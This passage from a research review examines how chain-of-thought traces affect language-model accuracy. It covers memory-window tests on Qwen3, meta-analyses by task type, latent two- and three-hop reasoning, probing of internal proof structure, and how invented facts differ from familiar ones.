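Later steps in the Qwen3 traces seem to depend mostly on recent text, as in the equation traces with regular states, even though nobody trained these models to write the state at fixed intervals. This is some of the best evidence that a finding from the synthetic tasks carries over to large language models.

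The 75% figure for GPQA-Diamond overstates how much ability the 14B model kept with 900 recent tokens, because guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model's normal accuracy works out at about 60%, so 75% of it is about 45%. Its advantage over guessing therefore fell from about 35 percentage points to about 20, a little more than half of the original.

The random-token control is also too harsh, because a model that can't see the words it has just written can hardly finish a sentence. Under this control, the model scored 16.1% on GPQA-Diamond, below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The control shows that models need recent, connected text, but it doesn't show which information in that text they use. A better control would keep the last sentence visible and fill the rest of the memory with a connected passage from earlier in the trace.

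Information may also reach the model from beyond the visible window. The vector for a token 70 positions back may contain information from tokens another 70 positions back, because the network could attend to those earlier tokens when it computed the vector. Over the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, information could in principle travel through a whole GSM8K trace this way. Recomputing all vectors from only the prompt and the visible text would prevent this.

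Finally, the models could always see the question, so they may have recalculated lost values or needed few of them. Their accuracy when answering directly would show how much of the remaining performance depends on the trace.

### Which questions benefit from a trace

Traces helped the models of 2024 mainly with mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Traces raised average accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a trace and 56.1% without.

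Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Writing out intermediate steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on the math dataset GSM8K, but barely helped on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

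Researchers also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models could often turn a problem into a formal plan, and writing a trace helped them execute that plan more accurately than predicting the answer directly. Giving the plan to a solver program worked better still. This fits the explanations in which a trace stores intermediate results, since the model doesn't need to store them when a program does the calculation.

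The lack of a gain on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, fits the chaining explanation less well. Writing out an intermediate fact should help there, as it did in the Bayes networks. *Omanic* suggests that it may not help because the model lacks some of the facts it needs to link. The benchmark tests models on each single-fact question separately as well as on the combined question, and groups the combined questions by how many of the single facts the model got wrong. The gain from a trace shrank steadily as that number rose, and with three wrong facts the trace changed accuracy by −0.7.

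Even when models got every individual fact right, they answered only about 60% of the combined questions correctly without writing out the intermediate steps. As in the synthetic experiments on chaining, knowing the facts was not enough to combine them reliably. The questions whose facts the models all got right may differ from the rest in other ways, though, since questions built from well-known facts are probably easier overall.

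Traces can also lower accuracy. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) found this on three types of task where people do worse when they think in words. In one case, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, did 36.3% worse than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so the trace may not explain the whole difference. The harm can occur without a long deduction, unlike in PITA's pigeonhole problems, where most of the failures were traces that never finished.

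### Multi-step questions without a trace

Newer models can link some facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Claude Opus 4 got 31% of such two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions right, about a half and a fifth, respectively, of the Gemini 3 Pro scores given earlier. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so this skill doesn't simply improve as models improve in general.

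Using a number as the link makes it less likely that the model has read the subject and the answer together, since texts about Tesla, for example, rarely mention radon. But this method doesn't rule out lucky guesses. Some answers are much more common than others, so a model that always names a familiar element will sometimes be right. Yang and colleagues identify both lucky guesses and shortcuts from having read the subject and answer together as problems for these tests.

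These results weaken any claim that large models need a trace to combine separate facts. But each added step lowers accuracy substantially. Going from two steps to three cut Opus 4's accuracy by more than three quarters and Gemini 3 Pro's by more than two fifths. These drops are consistent with the network having to fit each lookup into its remaining layers, although errors in recalling the extra fact would have a similar effect.

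### Whether the written steps cause the answer

The limited-memory test suggests that large models do rely on recent text, but it removes text instead of changing what the text contains.

Experiments that change the content of the intermediate steps give different results on different tasks. Inserted errors carried through to the answer in Xin's box task, but the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from such errors. The phrases of doubt and extra text in these models' traces suggest that they read the errors and worked around them rather than ignoring the traces.

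In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a deduction exists inside the network before it writes anything. Their main test problems consist of facts and rules in plain English, with known correct proofs. They added statements from the proof to the problem one at a time and trained linear functions on the model's internal state to estimate how far along the proof each statement was, how many steps separated two statements, and whether one followed directly from the other.

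The estimates were good enough to reconstruct much of the proof from Qwen3-14B before it had written any of its trace. They were best at about layer 25 and much worse when the model was given the statement without the problem. So the trace may partly record structure the model has already computed. However, the researchers supplied each statement, and recognizing where a given conclusion belongs in a proof is easier than finding the conclusion.

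Writing out steps seems to add to this structure. The proof was about equally recoverable at the start of traces that ended in right answers and those that ended in wrong ones. As the model wrote, the proof became easier to recover in the successful traces, while in the others this hardly changed. Good steps may help build the structure, or the model may have written good steps because it was already on its way to the right answer.

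Zhong and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing Qwen3-4B's internal state partway through its traces so that it matched the correct proof more closely. This corrected some wrong answers, which shows that the internal structure influences the answer. But because they changed vectors without changing the words, the result doesn't show how much the words contribute.

Proof that a model uses its trace would not show that a reader can understand the trace. In the theory of small choices, the steps only need to divide the problem well, and Nadgir and colleagues conclude that traces don't have to be human-readable.

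### Invented facts and familiar ones

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* provides the clearest evidence against carrying synthetic results over to ordinary use. Its fine-tuned models combined invented facts well with a trace but failed without one, as described earlier. They could succeed without a trace, however, when one fact was invented and the other had been learned in pretraining.

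A mixed question might ask who wrote an invented person's favorite novel, where the novel is real. The model learned about the person in fine-tuning and about the author long before. It has to perform two lookups in a row, as it would with two invented facts, so the number of steps can't explain the difference, and how the model learned the facts must matter.

One possible reason is that pretraining presents a well-known fact in many different sentences, which may let the network retrieve it in more of its layers. The network learns an invented fact from a few similar texts, so it may be able to retrieve that fact only in earlier layers, before it has found the first half of the answer.

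Tests that use only newly learned facts exaggerate how badly direct prediction does in large models. This affects the sharpest contrasts in the chaining experiments, where networks without traces scored 0% on facts they had seen only separately. A large model would probably fail less often on familiar facts.

The objection is weaker for long calculations. Xin's box task requires no stored facts, only keeping track of a result that changes at every step, and even the largest models failed after a few swaps when they didn't write out the intermediate steps.
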